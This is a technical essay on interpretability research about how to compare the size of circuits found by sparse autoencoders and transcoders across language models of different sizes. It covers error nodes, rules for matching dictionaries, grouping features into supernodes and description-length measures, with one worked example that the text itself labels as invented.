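Another way to find out how much a circuit relies on its error nodes is to delete them and test whether the features alone can still do the task. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) did this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a six-layer model. They trained SAEs on the residual stream and on the attention and MLP outputs in every layer. The SAEs' errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance.

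They found the circuits by comparing pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". For each feature and error node, they estimated how much the model's preference for one verb form would change if that node took its value from the other prompt. Nodes with an effect above a threshold formed the circuit. To test it, they set everything outside the circuit to its average value and computed

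$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the preference for the correct verb form, $C$ is the circuit, $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is a model with every node set to its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model.

Marks and colleagues found that feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half. But the feature circuits included error nodes, each of which carries a whole vector of activity that the features don't explain. The researchers acknowledge that counting an error node as a single neuron isn't fair, so they repeated the test without the error nodes.

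Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely damaged performance, and even large circuits couldn't make up for the loss by adding more features. Removing only the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did less damage. This is probably because the residual stream carries the results of all earlier layers, so an error there can contain information from any of them, whereas an MLP's error covers only what that MLP adds.

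Error nodes in attribution graphs resemble the less damaging kind, because transcoders replace MLPs and leave the residual stream in place. But Pythia-70M has only six layers, and the same loss at each MLP could add up to much more in a model with 36. Ameisen and colleagues' uncorrected replacement for 18L gives some idea of how far MLP errors can accumulate. It reproduced the model's most likely token only about half the time.

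Marks and colleagues also did the reverse test, removing the circuit and keeping the rest of the model. Losing just a few feature nodes left the model unable to choose the right verb, even with every error node still in place. The model therefore needed both the features and the residual-stream errors for this task.

Marks and colleagues also noticed that error nodes accounted for a smaller share of the total effect where the SAEs seemed better, and they suggest that this share could serve as a measure of SAE quality. Node count alone was a poor guide to how much a circuit explained. They kept one circuit, for agreement across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like"), small enough to label by hand. It had 86 nodes but a faithfulness of only 0.21.

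*RelP* (2025) introduces a different way to estimate each node's effect. It repeated the removal test on Pythia-70M and found the same pattern, so the result doesn't depend on how Marks and colleagues scored the nodes. It could still depend on their SAEs, which the later experiment reused.

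## Matching dictionaries before counting

Width, sparsity and replacement error all change the node count, so anyone comparing two models has to decide what their dictionaries should have in common. The table lists seven options, each of which holds one quantity equal and lets the others differ.

| Held equal | Left free | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Width per layer | Expansion ratio, total features, L0, error | How many features does each graph contain if every layer has the same number available? |
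| Expansion ratio | Width, total features, L0, error | How many if the number available grows with the residual stream? |
| Total features | Width per layer, L0, error | How many if the whole dictionary is the same size? |
| L0 | Width, error | Out of the same number of active features, how many matter for the output? |
| Activation error | Width, L0, output match | How many features does it take to describe each model equally accurately? |
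| Replacement score | Width, L0, activation error | How many if the same share of influence leads back to the prompt? |
| Training compute | All of the above | How large a graph does a researcher get for the same money? |

### Matching on size

Two models with different depths and stream widths can't match on all three of dictionary width, expansion ratio and total features. The open Qwen-3 transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used all have 163,840 features per layer, but they differ in expansion ratio and total features. The last column gives the L0 that Shabalin and Piotrowski measured at a single layer, two-thirds of the way through each model.

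| Model | Layers | Stream width | Expansion ratio | Total features | L0 at one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 28 | 2,048 | 80 | 4.6 million | 19 |
| 4B | 36 | 2,560 | 64 | 5.9 million | 35 |
| 8B | 36 | 4,096 | 40 | 5.9 million | 44 |
| 14B | 40 | 5,120 | 32 | 6.6 million | 56 |

Suppose a researcher wants a dictionary for the 14B model that matches the existing one for the 1.7B model. Matching the width requires 163,840 features per layer, matching the total number of features across layers requires about 115,000 per layer, and matching the expansion ratio requires about 410,000. The existing 14B dictionary is the right width by the first rule, 43% too wide by the second and 60% too narrow by the third.

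The argument for an equal expansion ratio is that a wider residual stream plausibly has room for more concepts, but the number of concepts may not grow in exact proportion to the stream's width. A researcher could just as reasonably scale the dictionary with the number of MLP neurons. The 1.7B model's dictionary has about 27 features per neuron and the 14B model's has about 9, so giving the larger model the same number of features per neuron as the smaller one would require 464,000 features per layer.

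There is some evidence that this ratio matters. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder features whose encoder and decoder both closely match a single neuron. These features made up 5.9% of the dictionary for the 1B version of Google's Gemma 3 and 37.1% for the 27B version, although both dictionaries had 262,144 features per layer. They attribute the rise to the larger models having more neurons while the transcoder width stayed the same. Dictionaries of equal width can therefore differ in the kinds of features they contain, as well as in how well they fit the model.

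A dictionary's stated width may also differ from the number of features in use. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained TopK transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B with two training codebases, keeping 64 features active per token in both. At a stated width of 262,144, about 259,000 features from one codebase fired at least once on a sample of roughly 200,000 tokens, compared with 83,000 from the other. Raising the stated width to 1 million increased these counts to 895,000 and 111,000. The sample is small enough to miss some rare features, but the gap is so large that it seems better to match dictionaries by the number of features that fire than by stated width.

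### Matching on sparsity or error

Equal L0 can mean equal per layer or equal over all layers, and models of different depth can't match on both. In Gemma Scope 2, a suite of dictionaries from Google DeepMind, the sparser Gemma 3 transcoders have an L0 of 45 in the 1B model and 41 in the 27B model at a layer two-thirds of the way through. If those layers are typical, the 26-layer 1B model has about 1,200 active features per token across all layers, and the 62-layer 27B model has about 2,500.

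Equal width and nearly equal L0 per layer don't make the graphs equally complete either. Shabalin and Piotrowski drew graphs with these dictionaries and reported the median replacement score for each model:

| Model | Layers | Width per layer | L0 at one layer | Median replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 262,144 | 45 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 262,144 | 47 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 262,144 | 47 | 0.50 |
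| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 262,144 | 41 | 0.49 |

Each row includes only prompts that its model answered correctly, so the prompts may differ between rows. Still, the score falls steadily, and a count from the 27B model's graphs would miss more of the computation because more of it is in error nodes.

Matching dictionaries on activation error directly addresses their incomplete description of the activations, but many different dictionaries can have the same error. At the rates Zhuo and colleagues measured on Qwen3-8B, making the dictionary nearly four times as wide or activating about five times as many features would cut the error by a fifth. The two resulting dictionaries would probably give different node counts. Matching on error therefore works best when L0 is also equal, although that may require a very wide dictionary for the larger model.

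Matching dictionaries on the replacement score is stricter for deeper models because errors compound along a path. A score of 0.6 allows a loss of 20% per step when paths have 2.3 steps, but only about 10% when they have 4.6. If the larger model uses more steps, it needs a more accurate dictionary than the smaller model to reach the same score, and that added accuracy can raise its count further.

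Draye and colleagues found that training directly for a high replacement score gave unstable and noisy results, so their library reduces reconstruction error as a proxy. A researcher who wants equal scores would therefore have to train several dictionaries, draw graphs with each and choose the pair with the closest scores.

### Matching on training compute

Ameisen and colleagues estimated the compute needed to train cross-layer transcoders for two Gemma 2 models. For the 2B model, training 2 million features on 1 billion tokens would take $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 210 hours on one H100 GPU. For the 9B model, training 5 million features on 3 billion tokens would take $6.9 \times 10^{21}$ operations, or 3,844 hours.

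Training a dictionary for the 9B model takes about 2.4 times as much compute per feature and token as training one for the 2B model. With the same compute and number of tokens that give the 2B model 2 million features, the 9B model would get only about 830,000. An equal expansion ratio would instead give the 9B model the larger dictionary.

Matching dictionaries by training compute makes sense for choosing between methods. Ameisen and colleagues used it to compare transcoder types, and found that cross-layer transcoders did as well as or better than per-layer ones for the same compute. It is less useful for comparing models, because a training method that needs less compute could change the node counts even if the models stayed the same.

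### An invented example with two models

The following numbers are invented to show how much the rules' results can differ. The small model has 24 layers and a residual stream of width 1,024. The large one has 36 layers and a residual stream of width 4,096. A researcher trains per-layer transcoders of three widths for each model, with the same L0 per layer throughout, and counts nodes on the same prompts at the default pruning threshold.

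| Width per layer | Small model: nodes | Small model: error | Large model: nodes | Large model: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 50 | 0.20 | 45 | 0.35 |
| 65k | 60 | 0.15 | 60 | 0.27 |
| 262k | 72 | 0.11 | 80 | 0.20 |

Each matching rule selects a different pair of dictionaries from this sweep:

| Rule | Small model's width | Large model's width | Nodes, small and large | Large-to-small ratio |
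|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal compute | 262k | 44k | 72 and 56 | 0.8 |
| Equal total features | 65k | 44k | 60 and 56 | 0.9 |
| Equal width | 65k | 65k | 60 and 60 | 1.0 |
| Equal expansion ratio of 16 | 16k | 65k | 50 and 60 | 1.2 |
| Equal error of 0.20 | 16k | 262k | 50 and 80 | 1.6 |

The 44k dictionary isn't part of the sweep, so its count of 56 is estimated by interpolating between the large model's counts at 16k and 65k. When the models are matched on total features, this width offsets the large model's 50% greater depth. When they are matched on compute, adding one feature to every layer takes six times as much compute in the large model, because its residual stream is four times as wide and it has 1.5 times as many layers.

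Depending on the matching rule, the same measurements could support a claim that the large model's circuit is 20% smaller or 60% larger than the small model's. The result also depends on where in the sweep the researcher applies the rule. Matching at equal width gives a large-to-small ratio of 0.9 at 16k and 1.1 at 262k, because the large model's count rises faster with width.

### Does matching on error bring splitting back?

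To match at an error of 0.20, the researcher has to compare a 16k dictionary with one 16 times as wide. Wider dictionaries can split features, so some of the 60% difference may come from splitting rather than from the model. The small model's own sweep helps to show how much:

$$\frac{80}{50} = \frac{72}{50} \times \frac{80}{72} \approx 1.44 \times 1.11$$

Widening the small model's dictionary from 16k to 262k raises its node count by a factor of 1.44. At that width, the large model has 1.11 times as many nodes as the small one. The corrected ratio would be 1.11 if splitting caused all of the small model's increase and affected both models equally, and it would stay at 1.6 if splitting caused none of the increase. The true ratio could fall outside this range if the large model's features split more readily.

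Using a narrower dictionary for the small model would avoid training a very wide one for the large model. However, Ameisen and colleagues point out that while smaller dictionaries may reduce splitting, they also capture less of the computation. Their best dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku has nearly twice the error of their best one for 18L. Matching the errors would therefore mean using a poorer dictionary for 18L, and both graphs would then omit a good deal of the computation.

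Widening a dictionary has drawbacks besides feature splitting. When Ameisen and colleagues changed the activations of upstream features in 18L and in its local replacement model, the effects in the two models agreed slightly less well for the largest dictionaries. Lower error on ordinary text therefore didn't make the dictionary better at predicting the effects of interventions, so a result at equal error is more convincing if it also holds at equal width.

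### A procedure for comparing two models

Since no single rule is neutral, a comparison should show how much its result depends on the rule:

1. Choose prompts that both models answer correctly with similar confidence, and attribute from the same output token in both.
2. Train or download dictionaries of one type for both models, at several widths and several values of L0.
3. For every dictionary and prompt, prune the graph at many thresholds and plot the node count against completeness.
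4. Retrain at least some of the dictionaries from different random seeds, which set their starting weights.
5. Compare the curves under each matching rule that the dictionaries allow, and report the full range of ratios.

### Prompts that both models can answer

Ameisen and colleagues evaluated their graphs on 260 prompts that the model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence. Shabalin and Piotrowski used a similar filter on texts of 8 to 20 tokens, keeping those where the model gave the correct token a probability below about 82%. These filters remove trivial predictions, but each is based on one model's outputs, so a researcher comparing two models needs the prompts that pass for both.

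Sometimes no prompts qualify. In Hanna and Ameisen's "a" or "an" task, the two smallest Qwen-3 models always predicted "a", so there is no graph of a correct "an" prediction from either to compare with the 14B model's. A graph of their wrong answer would explain a different output.

Simple arithmetic is more suitable. Ameisen and colleagues tested all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and 18L got 98.6% right while Haiku got 100%. Nearly all these sums meet the first requirement, so there are plenty to search for ones with similar confidence. Both models have similar families of addition features, but 18L's are less precise, so requiring correct answers from both models doesn't remove every difference in how they work.

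Testing only prompts that both models can answer limits the conclusion, because it excludes problems that the smaller model can't solve. A larger model might need no more features than a smaller one on the shared prompts, yet use many more on the excluded problems.

### Node count against completeness

The default threshold keeps the same share of each graph's own influence, so two graphs can have equal counts while one explains less. To see how a curve reveals this, take the 65k dictionaries from the invented sweep, where both models have 60 nodes. Suppose that pruning at other thresholds gives the following counts:

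| Completeness | Small model | Large model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 36 | 48 | 1.3 |
| 0.66 | 45 | 60 | 1.3 |
| 0.74 | 60 | 90 | 1.5 |
| 0.80 | 80 | 150 | 1.9 |
| 0.85 | 120 | Not reached | – |

The default threshold gives a completeness of 0.74 in the small model and 0.66 in the large one. The node counts are equal at that threshold, but the large model needs more nodes at any completeness both can reach. Its curve stops before 0.85 because too much of the influence in even its unpruned graph comes from error nodes, so the curves can't be compared beyond that point.

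Measuring node counts at a fixed completeness can change them a great deal. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for an acronym prompt at four thresholds. The default setting left 55 nodes at a completeness of 0.70. Linear interpolation between the nearest measurements gives about 118 nodes at a completeness of 0.80.

Completeness is also biased, because a graph with longer chains gets a higher completeness score for the same replacement score. It is therefore useful to plot node count against replacement score as well. If the large model's curve is above the small model's on one plot and below it on the other, the ranking depends on how the researcher defines an adequate explanation.

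To combine results across prompts, a researcher can measure both circuits' node counts at the same completeness, take the ratio of the counts for each prompt, and average the logarithms of the ratios. Averaging the raw counts would give more weight to long prompts, whose circuits can have hundreds of nodes, than to short ones. Resampling the prompts many times then gives an estimate of the uncertainty due to the choice of prompts.

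### Variation between training seeds

Adding prompts doesn't reduce the uncertainty from training each dictionary only once. Suppose changing the seed typically moves a dictionary's average node count by 10%. The ratio between two models' counts would then typically vary by about 14%, because both dictionaries add variation. Averaging over three seeds per model would reduce this to about 8%. A measured difference of 10% would be weak evidence that the models differ, whether each had one seed or three.

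The 10% is an assumption, because the available evidence shows which features recur, not how many nodes they produce. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared pairs of training runs for the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, each with a stated dictionary width of 262,144, and counted the features that appeared in both runs.

| Training method | Live features | Recurring features | Recurring share of live features |
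|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, first set of code | 259,000 | 21,000 | 8% |
| TopK, second set of code | 83,000 | 28,000 | 34% |
| JumpReLU, second set of code | 202,000 | 67,000 | 33% |

The two TopK rows show that dictionaries of the same type can differ greatly in how reproducible they are. A comparison that uses dictionaries from two teams could therefore reflect differences in the teams' training code as well as in the models.

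The node count can be stable even when few features recur across runs. One run might split a concept by topic and another by grammatical form, with two features active in each case, so the count would be the same. But if one run splits a concept and the other doesn't, the counts could differ. Only counting nodes with several seeds can show which case is more common.

The problem may be worse in early layers. In the TopK runs that used the first set of code, more than 90% of the features that closely matched a neuron also recurred, at both the narrowest and the widest setting. In every transcoder that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested, such features make up around 40% or more of the graph nodes in the last third of the layers, but at most a third of the nodes in the first third of the layers. If the recurrence holds in other layers and models, counts should vary more between seeds in early layers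 than in late ones. Reporting early and late counts separately would show any such difference.

### What open dictionaries allow

Hanna and Ameisen name the shortage of open transcoders as an obstacle to comparing model families and to studying larger models. The options are now somewhat better. Shabalin and Piotrowski used these per-layer transcoders, among others:

| Suite | Models | Width per layer | L0 at one layer |
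|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 transcoders | 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B | 163,840 | 19 to 56 |
| Gemma Scope 2, sparser | Gemma 3 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 262,144 | 41 to 47 |
| Gemma Scope 2, denser | Gemma 3 1B, 4B | 262,144 | 148 to 154 |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 32,768 and 131,072 | 52 and 53 |

Gemma Scope 2 is the best starting point for comparing sizes. Its sparser dictionaries have equal width and similar L0 per layer in four models, and its denser ones can be used to test the effect of L0 in two of those models. At the shared width, the expansion ratio falls from 228 in the 1B model to 49 in the 27B model, so other matching rules, such as equal expansion ratio, require other widths. The suite includes narrower dictionaries, and Shabalin and Piotrowski also used one with about 16,000 features per layer for the 1B model.

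The Qwen-3 transcoders have only one width, so they allow a comparison between models at equal width but not across a range of widths. Their L0 also rises with model size. Llama Scope covers only one model in this table, so it can't show the effect of model size. But one of its two dictionaries is four times as wide as the other at nearly the same L0, which allows a simpler experiment. Drawing the same graphs with both would show how much width alone changes the count.

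Some dictionaries are too narrow to be worth including in a sweep. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders with an expansion factor below 4, apparently measured against the number of neurons. Qwen3-8B has 12,288 neurons per layer, so by this standard it would need a transcoder with at least about 49,000 features per layer. A 16k dictionary like the one in the invented sweep would be far too narrow for it.

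Researchers who need other widths can train their own dictionaries. Draye and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 65,536 features per layer for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours. If training time rises in proportion to width, training every combination of three widths (16,384, 65,536 and 262,144 features per layer), three values of L0 and three seeds would take about 6,400 GPU-hours for this one small model. Varying the seed at only one or two settings would cut that substantially.

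The library by Draye and colleagues can save a model's activations to disk so that the runs in a sweep can reuse them. Compression reduces the storage for this model from about 20 terabytes to 4, but it introduces an error of about 12.5% in the saved activations. A researcher who plans to match two models on error should store both models' activations in the same way and measure the final error on uncompressed activations.

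### When a difference is robust

A difference is robust to the choice of dictionary if one model's curve lies above the other's under every matching rule, for every seed, over the whole range of completeness that both reach. Even then, the size of the difference can remain uncertain. Suppose the large model in the invented sweep had 90, 115 and 150 nodes at the three widths, with everything else unchanged. At the default threshold, the ratio would be 1.5 at equal compute, 1.9 at equal 65k width and 3.0 at equal error. If the rest of each curve showed the same ordering, the researcher could say that the large model's graphs have more nodes, but not whether they have 50% more or three times as many.

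The original ratios range from 0.8 to 1.6, so they don't establish which model has the larger circuit. The same is true if the curves cross, if different seeds reverse the order, or if no available dictionary satisfies an important rule. In each case the difference is unidentified, meaning that the measurements are compatible with either model having the larger circuit. This doesn't show that the two circuits are the same size.

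A researcher can narrow the range by deciding in advance which rules suit the question. Someone who wants to know about the models could reasonably leave out the equal-compute rule, which would narrow the original range to 0.9–1.6. Deciding after seeing the counts would make it too easy to keep only the rules that favour the expected result.

The rules can also agree and still share a bias. Per-layer transcoders can add a node each time a model strengthens the same concept in another layer, which can make a deeper model's circuit larger. With 36 layers instead of 24, this alone could produce a ratio of up to 1.5, the lowest value in the modified example. Repeating the comparison with cross-layer transcoders would test this explanation, although they can merge steps that the model performs separately.

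## Units of counting that depend less on width

Matching rules are meant to make two dictionaries comparable before their features are counted. Another approach is to count units whose number changes less as a dictionary gets wider.

### The splitting test

A simple way to test whether a measure of circuit size depends on dictionary width is to split one node in a graph into several identical copies that fire together. Each copy has the same inputs as the original, and the copies share its influence equally. The graph still describes the same computation, so the measure shouldn't change.

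The raw count fails. If ten nodes with equal influence each split into three, the count rises from 10 to 30.

A natural replacement is the effective number of nodes. Let $p_i$ be node $i$'s share of the total influence. The entropy of the shares and the effective number are

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = e^{H}$$

This measure needs no pruning threshold, and nodes with little influence add little to it. But splitting every node into $m$ equal copies adds $\ln m$ to $H$, which multiplies the effective number by $m$:

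| Change to ten equal nodes | Raw count | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| One node splits into three equal copies | 12 | 11.2 |
| Every node splits into three equal copies | 30 | 30 |
| Every node splits in proportions 70/20/10 | 30 | 22.3 |

The effective number therefore fails as badly as the raw count when the copies are equal, and only somewhat less badly when they aren't.

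Average path length, which Ameisen and colleagues use to measure a graph's complexity, does not change when a node is split into copies, because a path through any copy has as many steps as the path through the original node. But path length measures how many steps a computation takes, not how many concepts it involves. It also grows when a per-layer transcoder repeats one concept over several layers.

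A useful measure of circuit size should pass the test and also increase when a graph gains a node with a distinct role. A measure that gave every circuit a size of 1 would pass the test but not meet the second requirement.

### Supernodes

One way to make a count depend less on dictionary width is to group the copies of a feature and count each group once. Ameisen and colleagues call a group of nodes with a similar role on the prompt a supernode. In their "DAG" graph, the supernode for putting D in first place contains six features, while the one for putting A in second place contains one. Counting features makes the D step look six times as large as the A step, although each supernode promotes a single letter.

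Their formula for the edge from a source group $P$ to a target group $Q$, in simpler notation, is

$$\text{edge}_{P \to Q} = \frac{\sum_{i \in Q} u_i \sum_{j \in P} c_{ij}}{\sum_{i \in Q} u_i}$$

$c_{ij}$ is most naturally read as the share of target node $i$'s input that comes from source node $j$, and $u_i$ as the share that comes from outside node $i$'s own group. The formula adds up what each target node receives from the source group, then averages over the target nodes, giving more weight to those that get most of their input from outside their own group.

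Suppose a node supplies 60% of a later node's input and gets half its own input from a token. After the node splits into three copies, each supplies 20%, and the inner sum is still 60%. Each copy still gets half its input from the token, so the average is also half. The grouped graph has the same nodes and edges as the original, so it passes the test.

Grouping can also correct for repeated features in per-layer transcoders. When a Copenhagen feature at layer 1 activates others at layers 5, 9 and 13, the later ones get most of their input from other members of the group and have little weight. Adding the members' influences would count the same path several times, so a better measure of the group's influence is the probability that a backward walk from the output passes through at least one member.

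All this assumes that the groups are correct. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their decoder vectors and by their edges, but found no automated method that produced all the groupings they needed. They instead grouped features by hand, using whichever similarity mattered for the mechanism they were describing, a process they call somewhat subjective. Their simplified drawings also leave out features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as those that detect a maths problem. The number of boxes in a published drawing therefore doesn't measure the circuit's size.

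### Automated grouping

Several later methods automate this step. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons by what they do on a set of prompts. For each neuron, it computes how much of the neuron's activation comes from each input token and how much the neuron contributes to each likely output token. Two neurons count as similar only if they match on both. A clustering algorithm then divides the neurons into groups.

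On questions about state capitals in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they scored the clusters on three properties:

- **Similarity within clusters.** The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when nodes resemble their own cluster more than others. It was 0.07 with 16 clusters and 0.19 with 64, so the clusters weren't sharply separated.
- **Balance of sizes.** The sizes varied far less than with standard clustering methods.
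- **Opposing effects.** With 16 clusters, only 0.1% of pairs within a cluster had opposite effects on every output, against 14.4% for k-means, a standard method.

They also tested whether a language model could predict a cluster's effects from a written description of it. But the researcher chooses the number of clusters, so clustering can't measure circuit size. If a researcher asks for 16 clusters in both a small and a large model, the two circuits will be the same size by construction.

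*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) lets the number of groups vary. A language model writes a few short prompts about the concepts in the original prompt, and a program records where in these prompts each feature fires most strongly. Fixed rules then assign each feature one of four roles and a name, such as "say Austin". Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

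For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", their graph of Gemma-2-2B had 1,182 features, and the rules placed 458 of them in eight groups. A human grouping for the same prompt has 21 features in five groups. The rule-based grouping therefore has 22 times as many features but only 1.6 times as many groups. But the two groupings don't explain the output equally well, as their replacement scores are 0.53 and 0.30.

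To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for another state and amplified those for Texas, then checked whether the model's answer changed to Austin. This worked for 40 of 49 states with the automatic groups and 38 with the human ones, though the human version still used automatic groups for the other state. Random features never worked, and choosing features by influence alone worked for at most six states. The groups clearly contain features that affect the answer, but the test doesn't show that eight is the right number of groups, because merging two of them might have worked just as well.

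Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, give written descriptions of the features to GPT-5 mini and ask it to form the groups. They compared the results with human groupings on 15 graphs of Gemma-2-2B. The table gives averages per graph:

| Grouping | Features grouped | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 33.7 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 26.9 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 mini, top 200 features | 88.5 | 8.1 |
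| GPT-5 mini, all features | 207.5 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5 mini, all features, no final revision | 250.1 | 11.1 |

Going from the top 50 features to all of them increases the number of grouped features almost eightfold but the number of groups by only 17%. This is the most encouraging result for counting supernodes, but it doesn't directly test the effect of feature splitting, because the added features are less influential ones from the same dictionary, whereas widening a dictionary also replaces the influential ones.

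Patel and colleagues scored the groups by asking a language model to pick a group's member out of ten feature descriptions. The model succeeded 93.4% of the time for the full automatic groups and 66.6% for the human ones. In a separate test on two-step questions about capitals, the method found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, on 97 of 100 prompts.

### Does grouping bring back the choice of detail?

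The number of groups depends to some extent on how finely features are grouped. Patel and colleagues instruct the model to judge the level of detail relative to the prompt, so several southern states might share one group while Texas keeps its own. Without the final revision, which merges equivalent groups and drops irrelevant ones, the count is a third higher. On arithmetic, Patel and colleagues' labels were too coarse to show the known structure. Birardi and Paulo describe their four roles as a deliberate simplification of finer differences between features.

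A dictionary width of 163,840 features may be ample for a small model but barely enough for a large one, whereas a grouping rule can mean the same thing in both. For example, the rule "merge two nodes if their profiles over input and output tokens have a cosine similarity above 0.9" refers to tokens that both models share, provided they use the same tokeniser. Grouping Arora and colleagues' profiles by a threshold like this, instead of into a fixed number of clusters, would let the number of groups differ between models. A researcher could then plot the number of groups against the threshold for each model and see whether one model has more groups at every threshold.

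The grouping rule needs to be tested on two dictionaries of different widths for the same model. If the number of groups differs a lot between them, the rule hasn't removed the effect of width. None of these three studies reports such a test. Even a rule that passes can't separate concepts that a narrow dictionary has merged into one feature, or identify concepts hidden in error nodes.

### Dictionaries with several levels

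Grouping features fixes a dictionary after training, whereas a hierarchical dictionary includes both general and specific features from the start. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the field will need hierarchical dictionaries.

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries inside one another. For example, the first 2,000 features form the smallest dictionary, the first 8,000 the next, and all 32,000 the largest. Training requires each of them to reconstruct the activations $x$ on its own:

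$$L = \sum_k \lVert x - \hat{x}_{k} \rVert^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}$$

Here $\hat{x}_k$ is the reconstruction from the first $n_k$ features only. This discourages absorption. If the smallest dictionary has no feature for the word "short", its "starts with S" feature has to fire on that word, because no other feature at that level can supply the information.

A researcher could then count only the nodes from one level, but the same level may be more detailed in one model than in the other. For example, the first 2,000 features might include one feature for colours in a small model and five in a large one. The researcher could choose concepts that both models represent, such as colours and days, and find the level in each model where each concept has a single feature. This calibrates the levels for those concepts but not necessarily for others. Dropping the finer features also moves their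 contributions into error nodes, so the two graphs would still need similar completeness. Since attribution graphs use transcoders, the researcher would have to train nested transcoders for both models.

A meta-SAE is a second SAE, trained on the decoder vectors of the first, that expresses each of them as a sum of a few more basic vectors, called meta-features. Leask and colleagues used this method to break down the Einstein feature into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Splitting a feature into identical copies doesn't change the number of distinct meta-features, because the copies have the same decoder vector and therefore the same parts. But one Einstein node would count as three, even if the model treats Einstein as a single unit. The researcher also has to choose the width of the second dictionary, and a wider one could split the parts again.

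### Description length

Another approach keeps the features as they are but gives each one more weight if it comes from a wider dictionary. The weight is the number of bits, or yes-or-no answers, needed to pick one feature out of $n$, which is $\log_2 n$. Fifty nodes from a dictionary of 16,384 features take 50 × 14 = 700 bits, while 60 nodes from a dictionary of 163,840 take about 1,040. The second graph is 20% larger by node count and about 49% larger in bits.

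Description length has a long history as a way to choose between statistical models. The version in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011) adds the length of the model to the length of the data given the model. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply the idea to SAEs. With $D$ features in the dictionary, and $B$ bits to record how strongly each active feature fires, they give an approximate upper limit on the length per token:

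$$DL \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 features, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per activation, this comes to 1,405 bits. Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly takes 5,376 bits. The opposite extreme is a dictionary with one feature for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so that only one feature fires at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, apparently by multiplying the two terms in the brackets. Their formula adds them, which gives about 2,006. Either way, the extreme dictionary takes more bits than the SAE, although it is as sparse as possible.

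The same reasoning can distinguish useful splits from useless ones. Suppose a dictionary can represent two concepts, A and B, either with one feature each or with three features that never fire together, for "only A", "only B" and "both". The three-feature version always has a lower L0. But if each concept occurs 10% of the time and they are independent, three features take 0.954 bits per token and two features take 0.938. If each concept still occurs 10% of the time but they occur together 8% of the time, three features take only 0.685 bits and two still take 0.938, so splitting is worthwhile.

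The simple formula still fails the splitting test. Ten nodes at width 16,384 take 140 bits to name, but if each splits into three copies in a dictionary three times as wide, the 30 copies take about 467. Because the copies always fire together, a better code would name one to identify them all. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) uses such a code for dictionaries whose features come in fixed blocks. With 16,384 features in blocks of four, naming 10 active blocks takes about 98 bits, while naming the 40 features separately takes about 401. On activations from DINOv3, a vision model, block dictionaries gave shorter descriptions than ordinary SAEs at the same reconstruction error. Applying such a code to an attribution graph would again require someone to decide which features belong together.

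A full description must also include other things:

- **Position.** A 15-token prompt in a 28-layer model has 420 combinations of layer and token, which adds 8.7 bits per node.
- **Activations and edges.** At 7 bits per activation, 50 nodes need another 350 bits, before counting any edges.
- **The dictionary.** A single decoder vector of 2,048 numbers takes 14,336 bits at the same precision. This cost is small when spread over millions of tokens but overwhelming for one graph.
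- **Reconstruction error.** The receiver needs a correction to recover the true activations.

*On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) divides the training loss into terms for the error, the activations and the dictionary's units.

The bits needed to describe the error could easily make up most of the total. If the error behaves like random noise spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, reducing it from 27% of the variance to 20% takes about $\frac{4096}{2}\log_2\frac{0.27}{0.20} \approx 890$ bits for one layer and token. That is more than the 700 bits needed to identify all the nodes in the first graph. Much of the error may have no effect on the output.

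Ayonrinde and colleagues avoid this by setting a limit on the error and comparing only dictionaries that meet it. For two models, this means matching the dictionaries on error before measuring description length. They tested the approach only on images of handwritten digits, where features for pen strokes gave shorter descriptions than features for small fragments or whole digits. This result is weak evidence about circuits in language models.

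### Counting neurons

Counting the model's own neurons requires no dictionary and therefore no extra training, and a graph that includes every neuron has no reconstruction error. Arora and colleagues found a 200-neuron circuit for subject–verb agreement, but its size depended partly on how they ranked neurons. When they used integrated gradients, a common method that they ran with ten backward passes, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. With RelP, which needs only one pass, the difference disappeared. The SAE circuits could also include error nodes, which the neuron circuits don't have.

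The same method found small sets of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that link a city to its state, and changing them changed the model's answer. Neurons can therefore show intermediate steps as well as simple grammatical distinctions.

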